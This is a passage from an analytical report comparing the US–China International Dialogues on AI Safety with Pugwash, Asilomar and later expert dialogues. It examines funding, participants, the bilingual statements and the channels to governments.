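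The paper is more tentative about keeping participants' names secret. Secrecy protects people from criticism at home and prevents one controversial guest from discrediting everyone else. But participants may gain credibility from working openly on safety, and the public may take an anonymous group less seriously. As a compromise, the paper suggests that organisers name only some participants and say that the list is incomplete. It also asks organisers only to consider publishing a statement afterwards. It expects much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations.

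Pugwash gave participants plenty of time together outside the sessions to build trust. Kraft and Sachse list banquets, cocktail parties, barbecues, picnics, concerts, museum visits and walks on beaches. Guest and colleagues recommend shared meals and excursions for the same reason. They warn that trust can break down later if a participant's company does the opposite of what the participant argued for, so they want everyone to understand from the start how little influence some participants have over their employers.

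The guide's advice on money comes from one of Pugwash's mistakes. Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who paid for the 1957 conference, was well known for being friendly to the Soviet Union. According to the guide, which cites the historian Paul Rubinson, Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because so much of its money came from him. The committee later distanced itself from Eaton, and each national group paid it an agreed sum every year. The guide recommends using foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hard or soft line on the countries involved. Even so, organisers cannot count on looking neutral, since some groups avoided Pugwash because they thought it was too friendly to communism and others because they thought it was too hostile.

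The meetings would also include people from other countries, even if the main aim is to improve relations between Americans and Chinese. A wider group is less likely to see the meeting as a contest between two powers, and outsiders may consider it more legitimate, but the participants may find it harder to agree. Inviting the best experts from third countries could also leave the Chinese participants outnumbered, because most countries with many AI experts are allies of the United States. Of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not an American ally.

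Guest and colleagues want a comfortable venue on neutral ground that participants can easily reach, and they mention Singapore and Switzerland. Participants should also be able to get visas, since visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash. If the dialogue meets repeatedly, they suggest a balance between returning and new participants. People who return already know the rules and can become friends, while newcomers bring expertise and connections. Pugwash guaranteed nobody a second invitation, which left it free to choose whom to invite back.

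Pugwash existed to discuss weapons, but Guest and colleagues advise organisers not to dwell on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks or submarine detection, because people tend to think of national security as a contest that one side must lose. An accident with a powerful AI system could harm everyone, so they expect rivals to discuss accidents more cooperatively. They also worry that warnings can backfire, because they and their colleagues had repeatedly met people who reacted to the dangers of AI partly by wanting their own side to build it faster.

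The paper also advises organisers to stop participants from revealing technical secrets about how to build more powerful systems. Such leaks could speed up AI development, put dangerous systems within reach of more people, and make companies unwilling to send their staff. The paper suggests setting clear rules against sharing technical details, spending more time on concepts, and perhaps leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced systems. But it describes the added risk as small, because researchers who want to share a discovery can already publish it or present it at a conference.

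### Asilomar as a second model

The authors took different lessons from the Asilomar conference, held in California in 1975. Its participants were mostly scientists, who drew up safety guidelines for combining genetic material from different sources. They discussed practical precautions, such as altering organisms so they could not survive outside a laboratory. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought these discussions kept the scientists interested in the rest of the conference. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad then adopted recommendations from the conference's public summary.

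Asilomar was also more open than Pugwash. Berg invited journalists and believed their presence protected the scientists from suspicion that they had met in secret and imposed their conclusions on everyone else. Guest and colleagues think confidentiality usually matters more, but that a dialogue with a particular need for public legitimacy should consider Berg's approach.

Asilomar is a weak example of how to bring rivals together. By one count, only 12 of its 139 participants worked in countries that were not allied with the United States. Of those 12, six came from Switzerland, five from the Soviet Union and one from Poland. Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can write safety rules that public bodies will use. The IDAIS red lines, a short list of things that developers should not allow, have more in common with Asilomar's guidelines than with most of what Pugwash published.

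### Where IDAIS follows the guide

The table compares the guide's main recommendations with what IDAIS and its partners have made public. "Bent" means IDAIS follows part of the advice or the reasoning behind it.

| Recommendation | What IDAIS does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate together instead of negotiating | Discusses technical and policy questions, then agrees on a text | Bent |
| Keep secret who said what | Publishes subjects and conclusions but does not attribute arguments to speakers | Followed, it seems |
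| Consider keeping some names private | Names everyone who signs, but not most of the officials who join later | Bent |
| Consider publishing a statement | Publishes one after every meeting | Followed |
| Make time for social contact | Chooses comfortable venues, but publishes no social programme | Probably followed |
| Use non-partisan money | Receives grants from American foundations | Followed, as far as is known |
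| Include third countries | Invites people from Canada, Britain, Singapore and elsewhere | Followed |
| Meet on neutral ground | Alternates between Europe and China | Dropped |
| Balance old and new participants | Keeps the same four conveners and changes many of the others | Followed |
| Reduce language barriers | Publishes statements in English and Chinese | Followed in part |
| Avoid military subjects | Discussed cyberattacks and biological misuse in 2026, but by non-state actors | Bent |
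| Guard technical secrets | Includes people from leading AI companies and publishes no rule on secrets | Bent |

The biggest change is that IDAIS builds its programme around the statement, which Guest and colleagues treated as an optional extra. In Venice, the participants spent the first day discussing early warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. Those discussions became the basis of a text, which they presented to policymakers on the second day. In London, according to Tsinghua AIR, the scientists and governance experts drew up and signed their statement during a three-day meeting.

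People who have to sign a text by a deadline will bargain over its wording, even if they don't represent their governments. The London statement is long and technical, with separate lists of priorities for cyberattacks and biology, so someone probably brought a draft. This is a guess, but it would be normal practice, and the guide allows organisers to bring proposals to a meeting as long as the participants can still shape the result and feel that they are "co-creating" it.

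Pugwash conferences lasted three to five days, whereas the Beijing dialogue lasted two, with the second day set aside for officials and company heads. The shorter format lets the scientists hand officials an agreed document while everyone is still in the same place. But it leaves less time to argue, and less time for the unhurried conversations and friendships that seem to have kept Pugwash going.

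### Names on the statements

IDAIS is more open about names than the guide required. It lists the signatories of its first four statements, usually with their titles and employers, and a page on FAR.AI's website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows which statements each person signed. Naming signatories makes sense if the purpose is to show that experts in China and the West agree, because a statement by anonymous Chinese scientists would persuade few people in Washington. But signatories may face criticism at home for dealing with a rival.

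But the list of signatories does not include everyone who took part. Ya-Qin Zhang attended the Venice meeting, according to IDAIS, but is not on its list of signatories. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, joined only on the second day and did sign. The senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing and Shanghai remain anonymous. Naming some people and not others is close to the compromise in the guide, although IDAIS does not describe it that way.

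Pugwash was also open about who attended. Joseph Rotblat's 1967 history of the conferences contains full lists of participants. Pugwash and IDAIS both protect what participants say much more carefully than the fact that they attended.

### Venues and languages

The five IDAIS meetings have alternated between Europe and China. None of the venues was neutral, since Britain and Italy are American allies and China is one of the two rivals. IDAIS has not explained the pattern, which may simply reflect which partners offered to host.

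The Beijing meeting is the hardest to reconcile with the guide, which recommends neutral venues partly so that people feel free to speak. The co-host was the Beijing Academy of AI, which Guest and colleagues call a "quasi-government organization". The central government and the city of Beijing fund the academy, which also develops advanced AI models. Some participants may well have felt less free to speak as the academy's guests. Moving the meeting to Singapore would have solved only part of the problem, because Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government wherever they met.

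In return, IDAIS scientists were able to present their statement to senior officials and company executives at both meetings in China, which would have been much harder to arrange in Geneva. Pugwash had a similar experience. It held conferences in the East, the West and non-aligned countries, and Kraft and Sachse regard the 1960 Moscow conference as an important step in persuading Western governments that the meetings were relevant to them. IDAIS's choice of venues is therefore closer to Pugwash's practice than to the guide's advice, although Pugwash also met in the United States and IDAIS never has.

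Guest and colleagues warned that some AI safety terms have slightly different meanings in English and Chinese. They recommended translators who know the subject, and suggested that experts from both countries write a glossary together, which might also build cooperation. IDAIS publishes its statements in both languages but does not explain how it handles translation during the meetings.

Tsinghua AIR published the English original of the London statement with what it calls the official Chinese translation. The signatories write in English that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, but the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These are probably slips, since nothing else in the text depends on the numbers, but they show how easily two versions can differ, even in a document meant to express agreement between the two sides.

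### Who pays for IDAIS

The publicly reported funding comes from two American foundations. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, an entry in its list of grants, records two one-year grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures reports two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended. These were for SAIF's AI policy work in general, and SAIF also does research and advises other organisations, so the dialogues may have received only part of the money. The grants do not show what the co-hosts contributed, including the three Chinese institutes that helped to host the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. SAIF does not depend on a single patron with Eaton's reputation, although a sceptic in China might notice that both foundations are American. Open Philanthropy also knew about Pugwash.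 *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, presents a study of what Pugwash achieved and how philanthropists funded it. Open Philanthropy had supported the study through a grant to the Urban Institute, a think tank, and Karnofsky found the case especially interesting for people who want to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. He wrote this four years before IDAIS began, so it shows an interest in the model but not a plan to copy it.

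### The turn to cyberattacks in 2026

Guest and colleagues had advised organisers not to dwell on certain subjects, including cyberattacks. IDAIS had already touched on cyberattacks in the Beijing red lines, which cover AI systems that can carry them out or help build weapons of mass destruction. But in London, cyberattacks and the use of AI to make dangerous pathogens became the main subjects.

The signatories reduced the difficulty by writing about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals instead of armies. They asked governments to recognise a "common threat", and a criminal who shuts down a hospital or a power grid threatens both China and the United States. This fits the purpose of the guide's advice, which was to avoid subjects where one country's gain is the other's loss. The guide had also warned that its recommendations, written for a dialogue about accidents, might not suit one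 about misuse.

Still, it is hard to keep states out of a discussion of cyberattacks. The London signatories expected people with few resources to acquire some "state-level" capabilities within a year, and the people who know most about those capabilities work for governments and cannot discuss them freely. The signatories also asked the leading AI countries to share information about threats, although Washington and Beijing regularly accuse each other of hacking. The guide dealt with secrets about how to build better AI, but participants in a meeting on cyberattacks and pathogens also have to avoid explaining how to carry out an attack. The signatories recognised this danger in biology and asked that defensive research not advance offensive capabilities as a by-product.

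The two versions of the statement also define non-state actors differently. In the English text published by Tsinghua AIR, they include individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In the Chinese text, they are people or groups who act without authorisation from a government. A private company that hacks on a government's orders could therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. If the two governments tried to agree on whom to act against, they would probably disagree about such companies early on.

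## Who takes part

Pugwash and IDAIS both began with scientists and soon invited other people. The main difference is that Pugwash had almost no Chinese participants during the Cold War, while IDAIS depends on them.

### From physicists to advisers at Pugwash

About two thirds of the 22 people who met in Nova Scotia in 1957 were physicists. The others were chemists, biologists, doctors and one lawyer, David Cavers of Harvard. Hideki Yukawa of Japan had won a Nobel Prize for his work on nuclear forces. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, had won another for showing that X-rays cause mutations, so he could explain what fallout might do to later generations. Brock Chisholm, a Canadian psychiatrist, had been the first head of the World Health Organization.

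At least five participants had worked on the Manhattan Project: Joseph Rotblat, Eugene Rabinowitch, Leo Szilard, Victor Weisskopf and Mark Oliphant. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later helped persuade the American government to look into building a bomb. These men had first-hand knowledge of the weapons, but by 1957 other people designed them and governments decided what to do with them.

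As the conferences grew, more people came who advised governments or studied strategy, including the political scientist Henry Kissinger. Jerome Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow went to the Moscow conference of 1960, weeks before they joined the Kennedy administration. The Soviet participants were mostly scientists, but Guest and colleagues note that they had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs.

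Pugwash had only one participant from China in 1957 and none between 1960 and 1985, so it is a poor guide to how Chinese scientists behave in this type of dialogue.

### Counting the IDAIS signatories

The count uses the signatory lists that IDAIS publishes for its first four statements. These lists leave out some people who attended. Tsinghua AIR writes that more than 20 scientists and governance experts came to the first meeting, at Ditchley Park, and that some of them signed. That statement has 19 names. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not among the signatories. The table below stops at 2025 because, for the London meeting, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four conveners in its text.

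The table puts each person in one group, based mainly on the jobs IDAIS lists for them. Professors who also work for a company count as company staff, and those who run a state-linked institute count as institute staff. The state-linked institutes are the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry. "Organisers' staff" means people from SAIF and FAR.AI. The last row counts people who work in China, whatever their nationality.

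| Group | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic scientists | 11 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 17 (29%) |
| State-linked Chinese institutes | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 (16%) |
| Company staff and founders | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 (12%) |
| Former and serving officials | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 (10%) |
| Governance scholars and think tanks | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 (19%) |
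| Organisers' staff | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 (9%) |
| No post listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 (5%) |
| **Total** | **19** | **24** | **31** | **32** | **58** |
| Based in China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 25 (43%) |

IDAIS lists signatories with their later posts and honours rather than those they had when they signed. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, appears as a Nobel laureate under the Beijing statement, although he won the prize seven months after that meeting. The original list, with the posts people held at the time, is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, the Berkeley centre that helped to run the first meeting. Fynn Heide was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but he was also the press contact for the dialogues, so the table counts him as an organiser throughout.

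Some other classifications are debatable. Kwok-Yan Lam is a professor in Singapore who also runs the country's AI safety institute, and the table counts him as an academic. The lists give no post for Fu Ying, but she used to be China's vice foreign minister, so she counts as a former official. Reclassifying a few people like these would change a row's total by one or two.

Academic scientists are the largest group, but they make up less than a third of the 58 people. They and the state-linked institutes account for 13 signatures at each of the first three meetings and 14 at the fourth, while the lists grew from 19 names to 32. Nearly all the growth therefore came from other groups, especially governance scholars. FAR.AI called the participants in Beijing "leading global AI scientists", which describes the Ditchley list better than any later one.

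The organisers' staff provided 13 of the 106 signatures, including five of the 31 on the Venice statement. This is not improper, but a signature from someone whose job is to produce the statement is weak evidence that experts agree with it.

### China and the West

Four of the 19 signatories of the first IDAIS statement were from China, a share close to the Soviet Union's at the first Pugwash conference. The Chinese share rose to 54% in Beijing, fell to 35% in Venice and rose to 47% in Shanghai. It was higher at the meetings in China, as one would expect if travel and the hosts' contacts influence the guest list.

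The United States has a smaller part in the meetings than the phrase "China and the West" might suggest. In Beijing only three signatories worked at American universities: Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Canada also had three: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then in Toronto. This probably makes the meetings feel less like a contest between two powers, as Guest and colleagues hoped. But the London signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination, and an American professor can explain a proposal to Congress more easily than a Canadian one can.

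### Who comes back

Of the 58 people, 28 signed more than one statement. Fourteen signed two and eight signed three. Six signed all four: Bengio, Andrew Yao, Russell, Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. The fourth convener, Ya-Qin Zhang, signed three.

About six in ten signatories of each statement also signed the next one. The share of returning signatories rose from 46% in Beijing to 52% in Venice and 66% in Shanghai. Some of this increase is inevitable, because there are more former signatories to invite each time. Still, the number of newcomers fell from 15 in Venice to 11 in Shanghai, even though the Shanghai list was slightly longer.

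IDAIS therefore has a stable core, as Pugwash had in its committee, which should help participants trust each other. It also means that each new statement adds fewer new supporters than it has signatures. The statements have 106 signatures in total, almost twice the number of people who signed them.

### Builders, mentors and former officials

Like Hinton and Bengio, other IDAIS participants helped to build the technology they warn about. Tang Jie, who signed in Venice, is the chief scientist of Zhipu AI and helped to create its GLM family of language models. Three signatories have led the Beijing Academy of AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in the newsletter Logogram, describes the academy as one of the first organisations in China to develop large language models. Some IDAIS participants are still developing AI, whereas most of the bomb builders at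 the first Pugwash conference had left weapons work years before.

Hinton, who has left Google, is closer to the older pattern. He did not sign the Ditchley statement but signed the next three, and he traveled to Shanghai at 77. The conveners have other kinds of authority. Russell wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Bengio chairs the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments commissioned.

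The former officials bring political experience, which the physicist Klaus Gottstein thought scientists often lacked. Fu Ying signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN human rights chief, signed in Venice, as did Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's highest court. These officials know how a government is likely to receive a proposal and whom to call about it, though they cannot judge whether a particular test would detect deception by an AI system.

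For some Chinese participants, AI safety is also part of an official job. Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed in Shanghai, is a vice-chair of a Chinese working group on AI safety that Zhou Bowen chairs, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Nobody on the American side of the lists has a comparable position, but that may only be because Americans with such positions stay away.

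### Can the participants influence AI companies?

One objection to IDAIS is that its scientists do not direct the companies that build frontier AI. Bengio, Russell and Yao can warn about a dangerous model but cannot stop its release.

Seven signatories did work for companies, and six of those were Chinese:

- Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI
- Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance
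- Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun, which develops large AI models
- Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI
- Edward Tian, an investor and the chairman of the software company AsiaInfo
- Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic

Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft signed any of the first four statements, and neither did anyone from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot AI. The only link to Elon Musk's company xAI is Dan Hendrycks, who advises it but mainly runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

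The Chinese and Western company signatories differ in rank as well as number. Several of the Chinese signatories founded or run their companies. Bowman is the only company employee among the Western signatories, and IDAIS lists him as a member of technical staff, so no executive of a leading American AI company has signed. The objection that IDAIS cannot speak for the industry is therefore stronger for American companies than for Chinese ones.

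Scientists may also influence companies through the people they have taught. Fortune China (2024) calls Yao "the mentor of some of China's most successful tech entrepreneurs", and his former students may well hear him out. But a former student with investors and competitors can still release a model against Yao's advice.

The organisers also put scientists in touch with executives who do not sign the scientists' statements. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, met the scientists on the second day in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Lee could hear their case without endorsing their statement, which is useful for starting a conversation, but the public cannot tell whether the meeting changed his mind.

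Even signatories who lead an organisation do not always change what it does. HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, joined the other Ditchley signatories in asking leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. A later chairman, Huang Tiejun, signed the Beijing statement and has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted that this was achievable. Yet Logogram finds that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director did not sign the Shanghai statement, has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. These are only two institutes, but they suggest that a leader's signature is a poor predictor of how much an institute spends on safety.

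The Pugwash physicists could not command anyone either, so they tried to persuade governments. IDAIS participants can also try to persuade governments, which can regulate companies that never attend. The absence of American executives matters more if governments rely on voluntary commitments for AI safety, because the companies themselves then have to agree.

It is not clear why more American companies are absent, and IDAIS does not publish who declined an invitation. Companies may worry about trade secrets, or about how a trip to China would look in Washington. But people from these companies sometimes support similar statements. CADE, a digital policy project, reports in *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* that the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate campaign. He could do that without meeting Chinese competitors,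 so a dislike of red lines alone probably does not explain OpenAI's absence from IDAIS.

### Do the organisers choose people who already agree?

A second objection is that the statements prove little because the organisers invite people who already worry about AI. There is good evidence that they do. Guest and colleagues, including Heide, advised organisers to choose participants who would engage constructively, for example because they were keen to improve AI safety. Huang had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Max Tegmark, who signed the statements at Ditchley and in Shanghai, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.

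The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Gleave, Tang Jie and Brian Tse, who have all signed IDAIS statements. It also lists the heads of ControlAI and PauseAI US, which campaign for limits on AI development, and a programme director at Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants to SAIF. Some IDAIS participants therefore belong to a fairly small network of people who already support strict limits, though this does not mean that the campaigners influence IDAIS.

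Some well-known sceptics are missing. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but has publicly dismissed their fears that AI could threaten human existence. He has not signed any of the four statements. The lists would not show whether the organisers invited sceptics, because someone who disagreed with the text could decline to sign.

The objection is weaker when it comes to what the participants think should be done, because people who share a fear of advanced AI can still disagree about whether to slow it down. In 2015 Huang wrote hopefully about a machine "superbrain" that might be less narrow-minded than people. By 2025, despite having supported the pause, he said that developers should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it was too sharp, meaning that he wanted faster work on defences without slower work on AI itself. The Ditchley signatories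 had asked for tighter restrictions. They wanted developers of the most advanced systems to satisfy regulators before deployment, and even during training, that their systems would not cross red lines.

Logogram considers it unlikely that the Chinese scientists it studied, including Huang and Zhou, express concern mainly to please foreigners, because they made most of their comments in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences. It finds it more plausible that some experts want to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it. Chinese experts also tend to avoid public disagreement with Communist Party policy. They can speak more freely where the party has not settled its view, so their statements on those topics are better evidence of what they think.

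The organisers can reasonably defend choosing people who are worried about AI. A dialogue doesn't need a representative sample, and two days with people who reject its premise could easily be spent arguing about whether there is a problem at all. Pugwash also began with scientists who feared nuclear war. But choosing participants this way limits what anyone can claim from their statements, which show that concerned experts in China and the West can agree on specific recommendations. A politician who describes the statements as the view of "the scientists" is overstating them, because they are not evidence of how many AI researchers share the concern.

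Guest and colleagues also advised organisers to invite people with different views about the other countries, so that the group would not be all hawks or all doves. The lists don't show whether the participants' views varied in this way. This mix may matter more than the absence of people like LeCun, because an American official who distrusts China is more likely to be persuaded by someone who shares that distrust.

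### Commercial independence

Fadi Chehadé wanted the scientists at his proposed conference to be free of commercial interests and geopolitical pressure. Of the four statements, the Ditchley statement comes closest to that standard. No company staff signed it, although Dawn Song had founded the company Oasis Labs and Ya-Qin Zhang had once been president of Baidu. Across all four statements, nine of the 58 people had a current company tie, counting Song and Hendrycks as well as the seven company staff and founders. SAIF says it accepts no money from corporate AI labs.

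Commercial interests can lead people to emphasise the dangers of AI or to play them down. RealAI sells technology for protecting AI systems, and Logogram points out that this gives its chief scientist, Zhang Bo, a reason to emphasise safety. The company's chief executive, Tian Tian, who signed the statements in Beijing and Shanghai, has the same reason. A strict test of independence would have to exclude companies that profit from concern about AI's dangers as well as those that neglect safety.

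Such a test would also leave the dialogues with even less influence over companies. It would remove all the founders and executives who can change what a company does, almost all of whom are Chinese. If the organisers also excluded the state-linked institutes to reduce geopolitical pressure, the number of signatories based in China would fall from 25 to ten. One of those ten is Fu Ying, a former senior diplomat, and eight work at public universities. Hardly anyone with standing in AI in China could fully meet Chehadé's demand.

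## How the dialogues connect to governments

Scientists who speak only for themselves cannot commit their governments to anything, so an unofficial dialogue needs a way to get its ideas to officials. Pugwash participants passed the ideas on themselves, as many of them advised governments or later joined them. IDAIS also arranges sessions where its scientists present a finished statement to officials. Most of the known sessions took place in China, and there is no public record of one with the US government.

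### How Pugwash reached officials

The Pugwash committee invited people as individuals, but governments influenced who came. Soviet scientists needed their government's approval. Western scientists were usually freer to accept, though a host country could refuse a guest a visa.

Everyone at the conference spoke in a personal capacity, but a Soviet participant's remark could be a private opinion, an official position, or an idea his superiors wanted to try out, and his listeners had to work out which. The Americans could speak more freely, though not entirely so. In Venice, Bernard Feld felt that the US government was watching.

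*Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) quotes the Pugwash central office, which attributed the conferences' influence on governments to the standing of the participants. They included science and arms-control advisers, leading members of academies and universities, and "former and future holders of high government office". An adviser who heard a good argument at a conference could go home and present it to his ministry as his own view, without mentioning the Soviet colleague who had made it. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow were soon able to do this in the Kennedy administration.

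This arrangement needed no appointments with ministers, but it worked only as long as the right people attended and later held office. Gottstein and Matz find it hard to say whether Pugwash's more recent meetings have influenced governments. They also note that many other unofficial channels opened as East-West relations improved, which made Pugwash less visible.

According to Guest and colleagues, the Johnson administration avoided dealing with Pugwash because it feared accusations of consorting with communist stooges. Yet it exchanged messages with Hanoi through the Paris contacts of 1967, so its officials were evidently willing to use a Pugwash contact in private. A lack of public recognition is therefore weak evidence that a government is ignoring a dialogue.

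### IDAIS scientists agree first and meet officials afterwards

The first IDAIS meeting was connected to governments mainly by its timing. The participants published their statement the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened. The organisers do not mention a session with officials, but two signatories had links to governments. Sana Khareghani had run the British government's Office for AI, and Karine Perset worked on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

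In Beijing the organisers added a direct meeting, where the scientists presented their newly agreed red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This is the organisers' description, and they do not name the officials or their ministries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials had any power over AI policy. Officials can also easily express enthusiasm to distinguished foreign guests without committing to anything.

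The Venice meeting followed the same order. Policymakers received the statement and discussed with the scientists how other countries could help carry it out. The only policymaker the organisers name is Mary Robinson, who had left office long before the meeting. One signatory, Ong Chen Hui, is a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

In Shanghai, the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives after their own discussions. The World AI Conference opened there the day after the meeting ended, with a speech by Premier Li Qiang, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about AI safety in China. Many foreign experts and Chinese officials attend that conference, so the timing probably made it easier to bring the two groups together. IDAIS had also met shortly before a large government event in 2023.

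Neither Tsinghua AIR nor Tsinghua University mentions a session with officials at the London meeting of April 2026. The signatories addressed their statement to states, but it is not publicly known whether anyone delivered it in person to the American or Chinese government.

The IDAIS scientists agree on their text before they meet officials, so officials cannot weaken it and nobody can later accuse a ministry of having written it. But the officials also miss the discussion that produced it. A government adviser at a Pugwash conference heard which proposals the group had rejected and why, and could answer a sceptical colleague at home. An official who meets the IDAIS scientists for part of a day hears their conclusions and has some time for questions.

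Gottstein and Matz would also object to the IDAIS statements that the officials receive, because these consist mostly of recommendations. They think scientific advisers should set out several options, with the costs, risks and uncertainties of each, and leave the choice to politicians. Simple recommendations are easy to brush aside, because a minister can always point to some benefit the scientists left out. Gottstein and Matz make an exception for dangers the authorities seem to have missed, which they think scientists have a duty to point out, along with the remedies. This exception fits 2023 better than 2026, when the presidents of the United States and China were discussing AI themselves.

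They also note that advice often fails because it arrives at a bad time or goes to the wrong person. Few scientists know who in a ministry actually prepares a decision. Someone with local contacts can solve that problem by arranging the meeting, which is one reason the choice of host matters.

### The state ties of the Chinese hosts

Guest and colleagues say the United States arguably has no equivalent of the Beijing Academy of AI, the state-funded developer that co-hosted the 2024 meeting. The academy was therefore close to the officials the scientists hoped to persuade, and was also one of the developers the red lines would bind.

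Some participants' work already brings them into contact with the Chinese government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting, is connected to the state partly through the AI safety working group that its director chairs. Two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, signed that year's statement. One of them, Hu Naying, leads an AI safety governance group in an alliance of Chinese AI companies and institutes.

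IDAIS does not say who arranged the sessions with Chinese officials. Both took place at meetings with a state-linked co-host, and those co-hosts seem most likely to have arranged them. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang or the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying could also have done it.

The drawback is that some Chinese participants have to consider their employer when they speak. Guest and colleagues expected this to limit what participants could say and to affect how foreigners understood them. It does not mean that they only relay official positions. Concordia AI writes that the opinions Chinese experts published around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 were not official policy but helped to shape the debate in China. A Chinese scientist who returns from an IDAIS meeting with a new argument can contribute to that debate, which is close to what Pugwash hoped its participants would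 do.

### The missing channel to Washington

The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings don't mention a session with American officials, and neither do the two Tsinghua accounts of the fifth. Some of the unnamed policymakers in Venice may have been American. American participants may also have briefed officials privately, and an administration worried about its critics might ask them not to publicise it. But the organisers have announced their meetings with Chinese officials, and IDAIS lists no signatory as holding a post in the US government. The Venice signatory closest to holding one was probably Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

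The American physicists at Pugwash knew people in the White House, whereas IDAIS has had two documented sessions with Chinese officials and none with American ones. Chinese officials have been able to ask Geoffrey Hinton about his fears in person, while American officials, as far as anyone knows, have had to rely on the written statement. A hostile member of Congress could easily attack the dialogues because Western scientists appear to be briefing Beijing and not Washington.

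Others have tried to fill the gap from the American side. About two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, three researchers from American policy organisations went to China to discuss loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write that they did not represent their government but "made the American case", and that they found a basis for structured dialogue. People who work on American policy can probably judge better than most computer scientists what the US government would accept. But the three researchers went to present their own country's case, which IDAIS participants try to avoid.

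### Three other ways to connect experts and governments

Pugwash and IDAIS both invite individuals. Three other series have organised the relationship with governments differently.

| Series | Who takes part | Governments' part | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amaldi Conferences, since 1988 | Delegates of science academies and national scientific societies | A few officials have attended | Mainly proceedings |
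| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | Experts on technology and national security, including former officials | Can use the ideas or disown them | A glossary and points of agreement |
| Singapore exchange, since 2025 | More than 100 experts in 2025, some of them policymakers | Singapore's government organises it | A list of research priorities |

The Amaldi Conferences grew out of the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences created in 1980. From 1981 its members met privately with a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in Moscow and Washington. By April 1986 they had held eight meetings of two or three days each, on subjects such as weapons in space, biological weapons and the limits of the treaty on missile defence. *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* (Gottstein, 2011) reports that the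 Americans kept their government fully informed about the plans and the discussions, and that the two groups agreed not to issue communiqués, joint statements or public reports. IDAIS, by contrast, issues a public statement after every meeting and has no known arrangement for informing Washington.

In 1986 CISAC invited 11 European scientists to Washington and asked whether Europe could form a similar committee. The Max Planck Society in Germany replied that it had no mandate to advise the government, and the Royal Society and the French academy were similarly evasive about what they considered political problems. Only Italy's Accademia dei Lincei quickly set up a working group, on the initiative of the physicist Edoardo Amaldi. The academy hosted the first conference in Rome in 1988. The British, French and American academies did not take part as institutions, though some of their members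 came as private individuals.

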